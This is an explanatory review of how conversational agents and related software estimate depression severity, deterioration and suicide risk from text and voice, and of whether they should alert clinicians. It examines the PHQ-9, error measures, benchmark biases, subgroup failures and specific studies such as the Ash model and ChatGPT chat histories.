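# Detecting Worsening Depression in Conversational Agents and Alerting Clinicians: Errors, Thresholds and Consent

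## What is being detected, and how errors are counted

Conversational agents are programs that talk with people in text or speech, and many people now talk to them about their mental health. Some developers want these agents, or software running alongside them, to estimate whether a person is depressed, getting worse or in danger of suicide, and to alert a clinician when the estimated condition or risk is serious enough. Detection is passive when the software uses only what the person produces anyway, such as words, voice and habits of use, without asking them to fill in a form.

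The case of Sophie Rottenberg, reported in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), shows the appeal of alerting clinicians. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American and former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to her mother, her therapist "had no idea that she was suicidal". Months later, a friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, in which she had told ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, about her suicidal thoughts. The chatbot had advised her to seek professional help and given her a crisis line number.

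An agent may therefore have information that no clinician has, which is why detection is promising. In this case detection itself would have been easy, because Rottenberg stated her thoughts outright, but the chatbot had no way to alert her therapist. Nobody knows whether an alert would have helped her, or whether she would have written so openly if she had expected one.

### Severity, deterioration and crisis

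An alert can concern a person's present severity (how depressed they are now), deterioration (whether they are worse than they were) or an acute suicidal crisis (whether they are in danger in the coming hours or days). Someone who has been severely depressed for a year without change is not deteriorating, but someone who goes from good health to moderate depression is, even if many patients in the same clinic are more depressed. Either person could have a suicidal crisis.

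The three tasks also differ in how much data the software needs and how quickly it must respond. Judging severity takes only one estimate, which can wait until the end of the week. Detecting deterioration takes at least two estimates of the same person, each with its own error. A crisis detector may have to act within minutes on a single message. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a developer who reports that a system "detects depression" has usually tested it on severity alone.

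### Who is there to alert

Whether anyone can act on an alert depends on where the conversation takes place. When a clinic gives its patients an agent to talk to between appointments, an alert can go to a patient's existing clinician and into their medical record. The situation can be similar when software analyses the sound or transcript of recorded calls, such as patients' calls to a clinic's nurse line. At least one member of staff is then already in touch with the patient, though that person may not be a clinician.

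Alerts are harder to arrange in stand-alone mental health apps. Ash, an app from Slingshot AI, holds supportive conversations that draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, with no clinician involved. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), who all work for Slingshot AI and hold equity in it, trained a model to estimate depression from these conversations. They argue that automatic estimates are most useful where no clinician is present, since a service that already assesses its patients has little need of them. This seems right about the information the estimates add, but an alert also needs someone to receive it, and in these settings nobody is on duty. Tieleman and colleagues suggest flagging users for human review, which would require the company to employ reviewers, or recommending professional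 care, which leaves a depressed person to find a clinician.

General chatbots have a vast number of users and the weakest link to care. According to OpenAI figures reported by NPR, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent in any given week. That is about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which lets a user name someone to be alerted, provided that person agrees. If the chatbot detects talk of self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If they see a serious concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the chat. A therapist finds out only if the user or the contact passes it on.

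### The PHQ-9

Much of the research on severity and deterioration measures its detectors against one questionnaire, the PHQ-9. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, presented it as the depression part of a longer patient questionnaire whose development Pfizer had funded. It asks how often, over the last two weeks, nine problems have bothered the respondent:

1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
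2. feeling down or hopeless
3. sleeping badly or too much
4. tiredness
5. poor appetite or overeating
6. feeling bad about oneself
7. trouble concentrating
8. moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
9. thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself

The nine items follow the criteria for major depression in the standard American diagnostic manual. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Kroenke and colleagues divided this range into minimal (0 to 4), mild (5 to 9), moderate (10 to 14), moderately severe (15 to 19) and severe depression (20 to 27), partly because multiples of five are easy for clinicians to remember. A total of 10 or more is the usual cut-off for probable major depression.

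The total does not show which symptoms produced it. A person who answers "nearly every day" to item 9 and "not at all" to everything else scores 3, which falls in the minimal band. A severity detector that estimated this person's total perfectly would raise no alert.

Item 9 alone is also a poor alarm. It combines passing wishes to be dead with thoughts of self-harm, and it does not ask about plans or intent. Among the Ash users whom Tieleman and colleagues studied, 60.6 per cent gave an answer above zero, so an alert on any positive answer would have gone off for three users in five. Yet in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a study of adolescents who completed a version for teenagers, 67.9 per cent of those who attempted suicide within a year had not reported any such thoughts on item 9, so even this most lenient threshold would have missed two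 thirds of them. Only 4.8 per cent of those who answered "nearly every day" went on to make an attempt, so even the strictest threshold would have given about twenty false alarms for each correct one. These errors are perhaps unsurprising, because nobody designed depression questionnaires to assess suicide risk, as *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?* points out, and patients often keep such thoughts to themselves unless a clinician asks directly.

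Some research datasets use the PHQ-8, which leaves out item 9, the question about suicidal thoughts, and is scored from 0 to 24. According to *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, researchers commonly choose it when their study is not set up to respond clinically to reports of suicidality. Leaving out the item hardly affects how well the questionnaire measures severity. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, describe the PHQ-8 as performing "virtually identically" to the PHQ-9. But the omission is a serious limitation for crisis detection, because a model can't learn about suicidal thoughts from PHQ-8 scores.

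### How large a change counts

It is difficult to define how many points of change count as meaningful deterioration. Crossing from one band to the next is a poor guide, since a rise from 9 to 10 crosses the cut-off with a change of only one point, while a rise from 20 to 26 stays within the same band. The usual threshold is five points. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention* attributes this figure to Löwe and colleagues and also cites a stricter rule from Kroenke and colleagues, which requires the score to fall by half and end below 10.

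Both rules describe improvement. Using a five-point rise as an alarm for worsening assumes that the scale works the same way in both directions, which may be true but needs its own evidence. *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* explains that the talking-therapy programme of Britain's National Health Service counts a rise of six points or more as reliable deterioration, because a change of this size exceeds the questionnaire's measurement error.

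The six-point rule is thus meant to account for noise, while the five-point rule is meant to identify a change that matters to patients. The five-point rule has less evidence behind it than its wide use suggests. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, noted that researchers had done little empirical work on the smallest improvement that matters to patients. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, objected that earlier estimates were averages over whole populations. They looked instead for the change at which patients with a given starting score had an even chance of saying that they felt better.

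### Why forms are not enough

An app could send the PHQ-9, which is short, every week, but people stop answering. Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, reanalysed two American trials of smartphone apps for depression. Of 2,201 participants, 1,108 never completed a questionnaire after the first round, even though the trials offered money. These people had started out slightly more depressed than the rest (14.4 points on average against 13.9). Among those who continued, participants whose score fell by at least five points kept filling in the PHQ-9 for a median of 70 days, and the others for 49. In a trial of an online course, reported in *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment*, people who skipped the follow-up questionnaires had also begun with higher PHQ-9 scores.

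A service that looks only at returned forms will therefore tend to overestimate how well its patients are doing. The gap between 70 and 49 days needs careful interpretation, because people who stop early have also had less time to improve, and Hamitouche and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have recovered later, unrecorded. Either way, someone deciding whom to telephone has no score for these people.

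One remedy is to let the agent ask the questions. HopeBot, an experimental chatbot, asks the PHQ-9 questions in conversation and asks again when an answer is vague. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in Britain and China completed both the ordinary form and the chatbot's version. The scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.91, and 45 per cent of them were identical. Only 14 participants scored 15 or more on the ordinary form, so the study gives little evidence about severely depressed people. The session also took about 25 minutes, so people who are tired of filling in forms may well tire of the chatbot too.

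Passive detection can produce a new estimate of depression severity whenever a person talks to the agent, without asking them to answer questions about symptoms such as poor sleep. It still misses people who abandon the app, since they leave no conversations to analyse.

### Counting errors

A detector can raise a false alarm, by flagging someone who does not have the condition, or miss someone who does. The PHQ-9 is a good example because researchers have often compared it with diagnostic interviews. Negeri and colleagues pooled 100 such studies with 44,503 participants. In the studies whose interviews came closest to a clinician's diagnosis, a cut-off score of 10 flagged 85 per cent of the people with major depression and 15 per cent of those without it. The table applies these rates to 100 people, of whom 20 have major depression.

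| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more (flagged) | 17 | 12 (false alarms) | 29 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 (not flagged) | 3 (misses) | 68 | 71 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 17 of 20, or 85 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 68 of 80, also 85 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 17 of 29, or 59 per cent. A clinician who receives the alerts will notice this figure most. It depends on the base rate, and falls to 23 per cent if only 5 people in 100 are depressed.

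Whether an alert counts as a false alarm depends on how a case is defined. Kroenke and colleagues compared the scores of 580 patients with the results of an interview. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, only 36 had major depression, but another 34 had a depressive disorder with fewer symptoms. The study's definition makes those 34 false alarms, though a clinician might have wanted to know about them.

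The measured sensitivity of the PHQ-9 also depends on the interview it is compared with. Negeri and colleagues found that it fell to 64 per cent in studies that used fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can read out. With a widely used short interview, it was 74 per cent. They attributed this to the interviews, which tend to diagnose depression in people who do not have it.

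A detector trained on PHQ-9 scores inherits these errors because it learns to predict the questionnaire result rather than the diagnosis. Even if it reproduced everyone's score exactly, it would miss 3 of the 20 depressed people in the table and raise 12 false alarms. Its developers would report no errors, because they count errors against the questionnaire. A detector that judges a person correctly can also be counted as wrong if that person filled in the form carelessly. Tieleman and colleagues used a language model to check transcripts against the forms and found contradictions in about one in ten.

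Sensitivity and specificity apply to a single alert threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC). Pairing each of the 20 depressed people in the table with each of the 80 non-depressed people gives 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the depressed person has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The PHQ-9 reaches 0.90 in the clinician-style interview studies, which would correspond to about 1,440 of the 1,600 pairs in the right order. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, a detector that scored everyone ten points too low would keep the same AUC, but an alert threshold of 10 would catch hardly anybody.

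For detectors that estimate a score, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between estimated and actual scores, regardless of direction. If a model estimates 12, 9 and 20 for three people who scored 15, 10 and 12, it is off by 3, 1 and 8 points, and its mean absolute error is 4. The model for Ash had a mean absolute error of 3.98 on 422 users whose data was not used to train it.

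An error of four points is tolerable when telling mild depression from severe, but it is a serious problem when detecting deterioration, which may be a change of only five or six points. If a person's true score stays at 14 but the model estimates 12 one week and 17 the next, the person seems to have worsened by five points, even though both errors are smaller than the model's average. If the model always erred in the same direction for the same person, the errors would largely cancel out when scores were compared. A test that estimates each user's score only once cannot show whether this happens, and Tieleman and colleagues accept that their model needs validation against change within the same user before anyone relies on it for alerts about deterioration.

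## Estimating depression from what people write

Depression can show in both the content and the style of a person's text. Some people say outright that they sleep badly, feel worthless or take no pleasure in anything. Depressed people also tend to use "I" and "me" more often than other people, as well as absolutist words such as "always" and "never".

People with more depressive symptoms differ only slightly in writing style from people with fewer. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 with people who scored less. In their messages to ChatGPT, the higher scorers used 30.8 first-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words and the lower scorers used 25.3. The rates for absolutist words were 4.3 and 3.7. These differences are much smaller than the variation between individuals.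 If pronoun use in each group followed a bell curve, the gap would correspond to an AUC of about 0.58, only slightly better than chance (0.5). "She" and "he" separated the groups slightly better than "I" did, perhaps because the higher scorers brought up more problems with other people.

Open talk of symptoms is a much stronger signal. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) measured how much a text-based detector depends on it. They had a language model go through interviews with 275 people and pick out passages from each person that were full of depressive symptoms and passages with hardly any. The detector's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, although the same people were speaking in both. Such a detector responds mainly to what people choose to talk about. This is legitimate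 evidence, since someone who describes sleepless nights and self-hatred may well be depressed, but it is of little use with people who talk about other things.

### One week of conversation, one score

People open mental health apps to talk about how they feel, so their messages give a detector plenty of relevant text. Tieleman and colleagues studied 3,953 users of Ash who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages in their first week. These users scored 15.95 on average, and 81.8 per cent scored 10 or more. The researchers used data from 3,111 users to train the model, 420 to choose between versions of it and 422 for the final test.

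Tieleman and colleagues built the detector from Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model from Alibaba. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, from which its last layer predicts the next word. They replaced that layer with a regression head, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the user's total PHQ-9 score. The input is the user's first week of conversation, including the app's replies. If there are more than 300 messages, the software uses 300 evenly spaced ones. Training adjusted the head and a small set of extra weights inside the model to bring the estimates as close as possible to the scores on the forms.

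The output is one total, with no separate estimate for item 9 or any other symptom. The estimate is also for a period slightly earlier than the conversations, because the form covers the two weeks before it was filled in and the conversations come afterwards.

About 3,000 examples is not many for this kind of training, and fewer than a fifth of them came from people who scored below 10. Tieleman and colleagues therefore added pseudo-labels, which are scores that a model estimates for people who never filled in the form and that are then used in training as if they were real. They first had Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, estimate scores for users from a random sample of 3,000, and kept only the 521 whose estimates fell below 10, where real scores were scarcest. After training on this larger set, their own model estimated scores for another 1,892 users at every level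 of severity. The total, including the original 3,111 examples, was 5,524. The final version averages the estimates of two models trained on this set, one of which gave more weight during training to errors in the severity bands with few users.

The pseudo-labels rebalanced the training data. They add no new information about how anyone answered the questionnaire, and they pass on the mistakes of the model that produced them. The final model's average error over all test users was 3.98 points, only slightly lower than the 4.07 of a model trained on the real scores alone. When each severity band counts equally, regardless of how many users it contains, the error fell more clearly, from 4.67 to 4.22.

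All 422 test users had real questionnaire scores. The final estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with those scores (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none). At the cut-off of 10, the AUC was 0.88, the sensitivity 92 per cent and the specificity 64 per cent. The model therefore flagged about 312 of the 339 users who scored 10 or more, and about 30 of the 83 who scored less.

These results are good, but more modest when compared with simple baselines. The model's alerts were correct 91 per cent of the time, but flagging every user would have been correct 80 per cent of the time, because 80 per cent of the test users were depressed. The model's average error was 3.98 points. Judging from the spread of scores, predicting 16 points for everyone would give an average error of about five points, so using a week of conversation reduces the error by roughly a fifth.

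### The pull towards the middle

The model was least accurate for the people with the highest and lowest scores.

| Severity on the questionnaire | Test users | Estimate in the right band | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0 to 4) | 29 | 1 (3%) | 6.4 |
| Mild (5 to 9) | 54 | 31 (57%) | 3.1 |
| Moderate (10 to 14) | 92 | 46 (50%) | 3.4 |
| Moderately severe (15 to 19) | 120 | 54 (45%) | 3.1 |
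| Severe (20 to 27) | 127 | 51 (40%) | 5.0 |

The model put only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the right band, and it rated ten of them as moderately depressed or worse. It put 40 per cent of the 127 severe cases in the severe band. It placed most of the rest one band too low, but rated 20 as moderate or mild.

This is to be expected from a model that is often unsure. If a conversation would fit any score from 12 to 24, an estimate of 18 gives the smallest average error, so estimates move towards the middle whenever there is little evidence. Tieleman and colleagues also attribute the poor result at the low end to the training data, which included very few people with minimal symptoms.

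The drift is a serious problem for a clinic that wants to be alerted to severe cases, because an alert set at an estimated 20 points would have missed 60 per cent of them. But the model still ranks people fairly well, with an AUC above 0.80 at every cut-off tested between 3 and 24, so a clinic could catch many more severe cases by setting the threshold several points lower. This would also cause more false alarms.

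Some of the error may come from the questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues audited the forms by having Claude Opus 4.8 read 750 users' transcripts. The overall rate of contradictions was 10.1 per cent, but it was 33.3 per cent among users in the minimal band and below 3 per cent in the two middle bands. A quarter of the forms in the minimal band had a zero for every question. People who sign up for a mental health app and then report no symptoms may have just clicked through the form.

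The audit's judge was a language model, and the study reports no check of its verdicts by clinicians. A judge that tended to label any therapy-like conversation as distressed would also find most of its contradictions among the low scorers. Inaccurate forms can't explain much of the error at the top of the scale, where the audit found contradictions in only 7.5 per cent of transcripts but the model's severity estimates put 60 per cent of users in too low a band.

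Outside researchers cannot easily settle such questions because Slingshot AI keeps the conversations confidential to protect its users and has not released its code. The only evidence on how well the model works therefore comes from the company that would sell it.

### Everyday ChatGPT histories

Most people who use a general chatbot are not there to talk about their feelings. Sehgal and colleagues, who work at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants donated their chat histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and filled in the PHQ-8. Of these participants, 195 scored 10 or more. Even in this group, only 5.7 per cent of conversations were about mental health, against 3.1 per cent among the others. (The higher scorers also used ChatGPT more at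 night, which is a clue of a different kind.)

The researchers then tried to predict from the text alone who had scored 10 or more. Their best detector used LIWC, a program that counts how often words from categories such as pronouns, anxiety or work appear in a text. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turned the counts into a probability of depression. The researchers always tested the detector on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

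The AUC was 0.591. At the default threshold, the detector flagged about 95 of the 195 people it was looking for, a sensitivity (recall) of 0.487. It also flagged about 184 of the 571 others, so its positive predictive value (precision) was 0.341, compared with about 0.25 for choosing people at random. Sehgal and colleagues judged this performance "too weak to justify silent screening from private histories".

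### Visits to the doctor

Conversations in primary care fall between the two, because they are about health but depression is rarely the stated reason for the visit. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 1,108 visits, made between 2002 and 2006 at 12 clinics in the Puget Sound region of Washington State. Of the patients, 253 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Software transcribed the recordings, so the detectors worked from text, as with the chatbots.

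GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the best results, with an AUC of 0.774. Chen and colleagues gave it no training examples, only an instruction to act as an experienced psychiatrist and estimate the probability that the patient was at high risk of depression. At the threshold they chose, it flagged about 187 of the 253 depressed patients (74 per cent) and raised about 283 false alarms, so 40 per cent of its alerts were correct.

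Chen and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which primary care doctors, working without help, recognised about half of their depressed patients, and 42 per cent of their diagnoses of depression were right. The model's alerts would then be about as reliable as a doctor's diagnosis, and would detect about 50 per cent more cases. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers chose its threshold using the same visits they tested it on, and the doctors' figures come from other patients in other clinics. Recordings from twenty years ago cannot show whether a doctor and a model together would do better than a doctor alone.

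On 92 visits that people had also transcribed by hand, the transcription software got 45 per cent of words wrong, though Chen and colleagues think poor audio and the placeholders for private details in the hand-made transcripts inflated this figure. A model could still rank patients fairly well, which suggests that it relied more on the general sense of the conversation than on exact wording. GPT-OSS reached an AUC of 0.675 from just the first 128 tokens of the patient's speech (a token is a word or part of one). That is too weak for a diagnosis, but it might be enough to prompt a doctor to give the PHQ-9 before the visit ends.

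### Why the results differ so much

Two detectors that estimate depression from chatbot conversations had very different AUCs, 0.88 for Ash and 0.59 for ChatGPT. The studies differ in what people talked about, how the software processed the text, who took part and when they filled in the form.

Part of the gap must come from what people talk about, since Ash users talk about their mood and ChatGPT users mostly want help with a task. Sehgal and colleagues found that the differences in how much people disclosed were concentrated in conversations about health, and were small and statistically unreliable in a random sample of other conversations.

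Yet a typical higher scorer had about a hundred conversations, so 5.7 per cent amounts to around six about mental health. A reader might learn a good deal from those six, but word counts over the whole history combine them with many more conversations about unrelated topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

There is good evidence that the method matters too. Chen and colleagues tried word counts and a large language model on the same visits. With only the patients' words, LIWC counts with logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.557, about as weak as in the ChatGPT study, while GPT-OSS reached 0.736. Ishikawa and Duke found a similar gap on recorded interviews. A large language model that read the transcripts reached 0.825, and a smaller text model that they trained for the purpose reached 0.647, although the large model also saw the interviewer's questions. Sehgal and colleagues did not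 test a large language model as a predictor, so their result is better evidence about word counts than about what ChatGPT histories contain.

The effect of the different samples is harder to judge. Ash users were far more depressed, but a higher base rate does not in itself raise the AUC. The ChatGPT users were not clustered around the cut-off, where people are hardest to tell apart, since the groups below and above it averaged 3.8 and 14.1 points. Selection may matter more, because the Ash study included only people who had completed a form about their symptoms and then kept talking, and such people are probably more open than most. The Ash study also had training data from several times as many people.

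The remaining difference is that the PHQ-8 covers two weeks, while the typical ChatGPT history covered 13 months. Someone who was depressed last winter but has since recovered counts as a non-case, even though their history still includes messages from that winter. Limiting the analysis to recent messages helped up to a point. When Sehgal and colleagues looked only at the 90 days before the survey, the gap in first-person pronouns widened from 5.5 to 8.5 per 1,000 words. In the last 14 days it shrank to 4.6, possibly by chance, because the typical participant had only seven conversations in that period. The researchers did not rerun the predictor on these shorter windows.

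The subject and the method therefore look like the main causes, with timing a smaller one. Running the same detector on both kinds of conversation would settle the question, but neither team did. Until then, Ash's figures are weak evidence of how well a general chatbot could detect depression, and the ChatGPT figures don't show that detection is impossible.

### When the interviewer gives the answer away

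Much of the older evidence comes from recorded interviews rather than from either kind of chatbot. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed 129 results and found that 73 used a single family of these interviews. Its best-known member, DAIC-WOZ, contains 189 interviews that an animated character called Ellie conducted with American participants, who also filled in the PHQ-8. A person in another room chose Ellie's lines from a list of 191 prompts, although she appears automatic. A later version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants and includes interviews in which Ellie was automatic.

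A detector given the whole transcript can use those prompts to make its prediction. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained some models on the participants' words alone and others on the interviewer's words alone. They used a Longformer, a language model for long texts, and a graph network, which works more like a keyword search. Their data also included ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews whose depressed participants had been diagnosed by clinicians. The table gives their results as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a score of 1 is perfect.

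| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

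On ANDROIDS, a model could identify the depressed participants almost perfectly without using anything they said. On DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer's words were slightly more informative than the participant's in the development set, which researchers use to choose a model's settings. Results were mixed on the test set, which is kept out of those choices, and the Longformer did much better there with the participant's words. The bias exists, but some models depend on it more than others.

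Watawana and colleagues found that, in the DAIC interviews, the graph network relied mainly on the interviewer Ellie's questions about how participants cope, whether they still go to therapy and whether they find it useful. Her next question depends on the previous answer. Only participants who still see a therapist are asked whether it helps, so the questions themselves reveal treatment history. A detector that relies on them will fail as soon as the script changes.

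The same thing can happen without a script. In the primary care study, GPT-OSS did about as well from the doctors' words alone (an AUC of 0.743) as from the patients' (0.736). Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors unconsciously adapt their language to depressed patients. A simpler explanation is that some doctors already knew about the depression and were asking about it. The reported results do not separate those patients from the undiagnosed ones, whom an alert is supposed to find. ChatGPT's replies also differed between the two groups of users, and those to the higher scorers contained more pronouns and less about work.

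Ash's detector reads the app's replies as well as the user's messages, and none of the versions that Tieleman and colleagues compare uses the user's messages alone. This may be fine as long as the agent stays the same, since its replies could fairly summarize what the user has told it. But if the company updates the agent so that it replies differently, the estimates could shift even though the users haven't changed, and someone would have to retest the detector.

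The interview datasets are also small and contain errors. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten DAIC-WOZ sessions because of known problems, such as transcripts out of sync with the audio. The official E-DAIC test set has only 56 people. Ishikawa and Duke ran 96 versions of a detector on it. The version that did best in cross-validation on the other participants ranked twentieth on the test set, and the version that did best on the test set had ranked forty-first in cross-validation.

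*HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) divides the symptoms among several language-model agents, has another agent check the result and then adjusts the scores statistically. On the official test, it reports a mean absolute error of 3.41 points on the PHQ-8 and a macro-F1 of 0.81. It also quotes lower macro-F1 scores for general models from another study, from 0.68 for GPT-5.5 to 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new system classified 47 of 56 people (84 per cent) correctly, so different results for two or three people could change whether it looks clearly better than its rivals. Ishikawa and Duke tested their own detector on each of the 275 participants after training it on the other 274, and got a macro-F1 of 0.723, which is lower than many published scores but probably more trustworthy.

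A detector that works on one set of interviews may not work on another either. Ishikawa and Duke took a published detector that had reached an F1 of 0.95 on the Chinese interviews it was built for and ran it unchanged on a different Chinese set, where its macro-F1 was 0.265. Its AUC there was 0.672, so it could still rank people to some extent, but its alert threshold did not work for the new group.

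Fisher and colleagues found a similar pattern across the literature. Average accuracy was 84 per cent in structured interviews and 70 per cent in exchanges between patients and therapists, which are much closer to the conversations an agent would have. The lower figure is very uncertain because it comes from only two studies. Both figures are probably too high, since the reviewers used the best-performing model from each study.

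### Agents that bring up the symptoms

If users do not mention their symptoms, an agent can steer the conversation towards them. HopeBot did this openly, by going through the PHQ-9. In 2025, eRisk, a research competition on detecting mental health risks from online text, set the harder task of finding out how depressed someone is without asking directly whether they are depressed.

*DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers built twelve chatbot personas from real people's online writing. Each team had to talk to each persona, estimate its score on the Beck Depression Inventory (a 21-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 63) and name up to four main symptoms.

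Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, won with two language models. One talked to the persona. The other read the conversation after each reply, scored each of the 21 symptoms from 0 to 3, and either chose which symptom to raise next or ended the conversation if it had enough information. Their first attempt used a single model, which could not keep the conversation natural while tracking the symptoms. The conversations were short, averaging between six and seven messages.

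The team tried three conversational styles. When the agent replied with empathy before each question, it put 8 of the 12 personas in the right severity category. When it added a personal experience, which a chatbot has to invent, it got 7 right, and when it only asked questions it got 5. With twelve personas, these differences could easily be due to chance. All three versions were poor at finding the main symptoms, with a hit rate of 0.29 at best. An agent can therefore get the overall severity roughly right and still report the wrong symptoms to a clinician.

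Nobody knows how well this would work with patients. A persona has a fixed level of depression and a manner that its designers chose, whereas real people may change the subject, make light of things or stop replying. Indirect questions also let an agent assess people without their realising it, which makes consent more difficult.

Another eRisk task used real discussions, mostly from the forum site Reddit. The software received each person's posts one at a time, along with other people's replies, and had to decide when to raise an alert. The best team caught 94 per cent of the depressed users, and 77 per cent of its alerts were correct. Marmol-Romero and colleagues caught all of the depressed users, but at best 24 per cent of their alerts were correct. Miyaguchi and colleagues also caught all of them, with 11 per cent of alerts correct. About 11 per cent of the users in the data they describe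 were depressed, so flagging every user would have done just as well.

Another weakness of forum data is that often nobody has assessed the people in it. To get more training examples, Marmol-Romero and colleagues collected posts from a Reddit forum about depression and counted every author as at risk. A model trained this way may learn to recognise the kind of post that appears in such a forum, whether or not the author is depressed. Fisher and colleagues left out studies that relied only on social media, partly for this reason. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, object that most earlier reviews included studies with weak labels, which made their results less reliable.

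### Whose language the markers describe

A detector can work for one group of people and fail for another, even when every label comes from a proper questionnaire. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, a 2024 study cited by Tieleman and colleagues, Rai and colleagues trained a model on Facebook posts by White participants. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with questionnaire scores among other White participants, but only 0.13 among Black participants. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores among White participants and less than 2 per cent among Black participants.

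An estimate from that model would therefore be close to worthless for a Black user, but to the clinician it would look like any other user's. An average over all users can hide this failure if most of them are White. Detectors for chatbots could fail in the same way, but a model that picks up open talk of symptoms may depend less on pronouns and other markers of style. Tieleman and colleagues call for results by subgroup but report none for Ash. Sehgal and colleagues recorded their participants' race, but only 71 of the 766 were Black and only 12 of those scored 10 or more, too few to show whether a detector works for Black users.

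## Estimating depression from the voice

When people speak to an agent, the software can use the sound of their speech as well as their words. Depression often slows thought and movement, which can affect speech because speaking requires coordinating the breath, larynx and mouth. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, list the usual changes as less variation in pitch, longer pauses, slower speech, and more jitter and shimmer. Jitter is slight irregularity in the timing of the vocal folds' vibrations, and shimmer is slight irregularity in their strength. High values make a voice sound shaky or hoarse. Depressed people also tend to speak more quietly.

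These measures are easy to misread. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 patients with major depression and 71 healthy people at two German clinics. Each participant described a positive and a negative event from their life. In the negative story, the patients paused for a total of 47 seconds on average, against 17 seconds for the healthy participants. But the patients also told much longer stories, averaging 175 words against 72, which is surprising if their speech had slowed down. On these averages, pauses took up 58 per cent of the patients' recordings and 56 per cent of the healthy participants'. A detector that relied on total pause time would mostly measure how long people talked.

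### Calls to a health insurer

Older detectors calculate a fixed list of such measures and combine them statistically. Many newer ones feed the recording itself into a neural network, and training determines which patterns in the sound count towards the estimate. Ellipsis Health, an American company, combines such a network with a second model that works from the transcript. Karlin, Henry and colleagues tested the system in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025), using telephone calls between health plan members and case managers, the staff who help them with their care. The researchers work for Ellipsis and for Highmark Health, which supplied the calls.

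Software first separates the two speakers and transcribes the call. The acoustic model processes the raw audio of the member's speech. Ellipsis built this model on wav2vec 2.0, an open-source network already trained on large amounts of speech, and trained it further on its own recordings. Several networks score short segments of the call, and others combine those results into one acoustic score. The language model processes the words of both speakers. It is a Longformer, the type of long-text model that Watawana and colleagues used on interviews. The final estimate is a weighted sum of the two models' scores.

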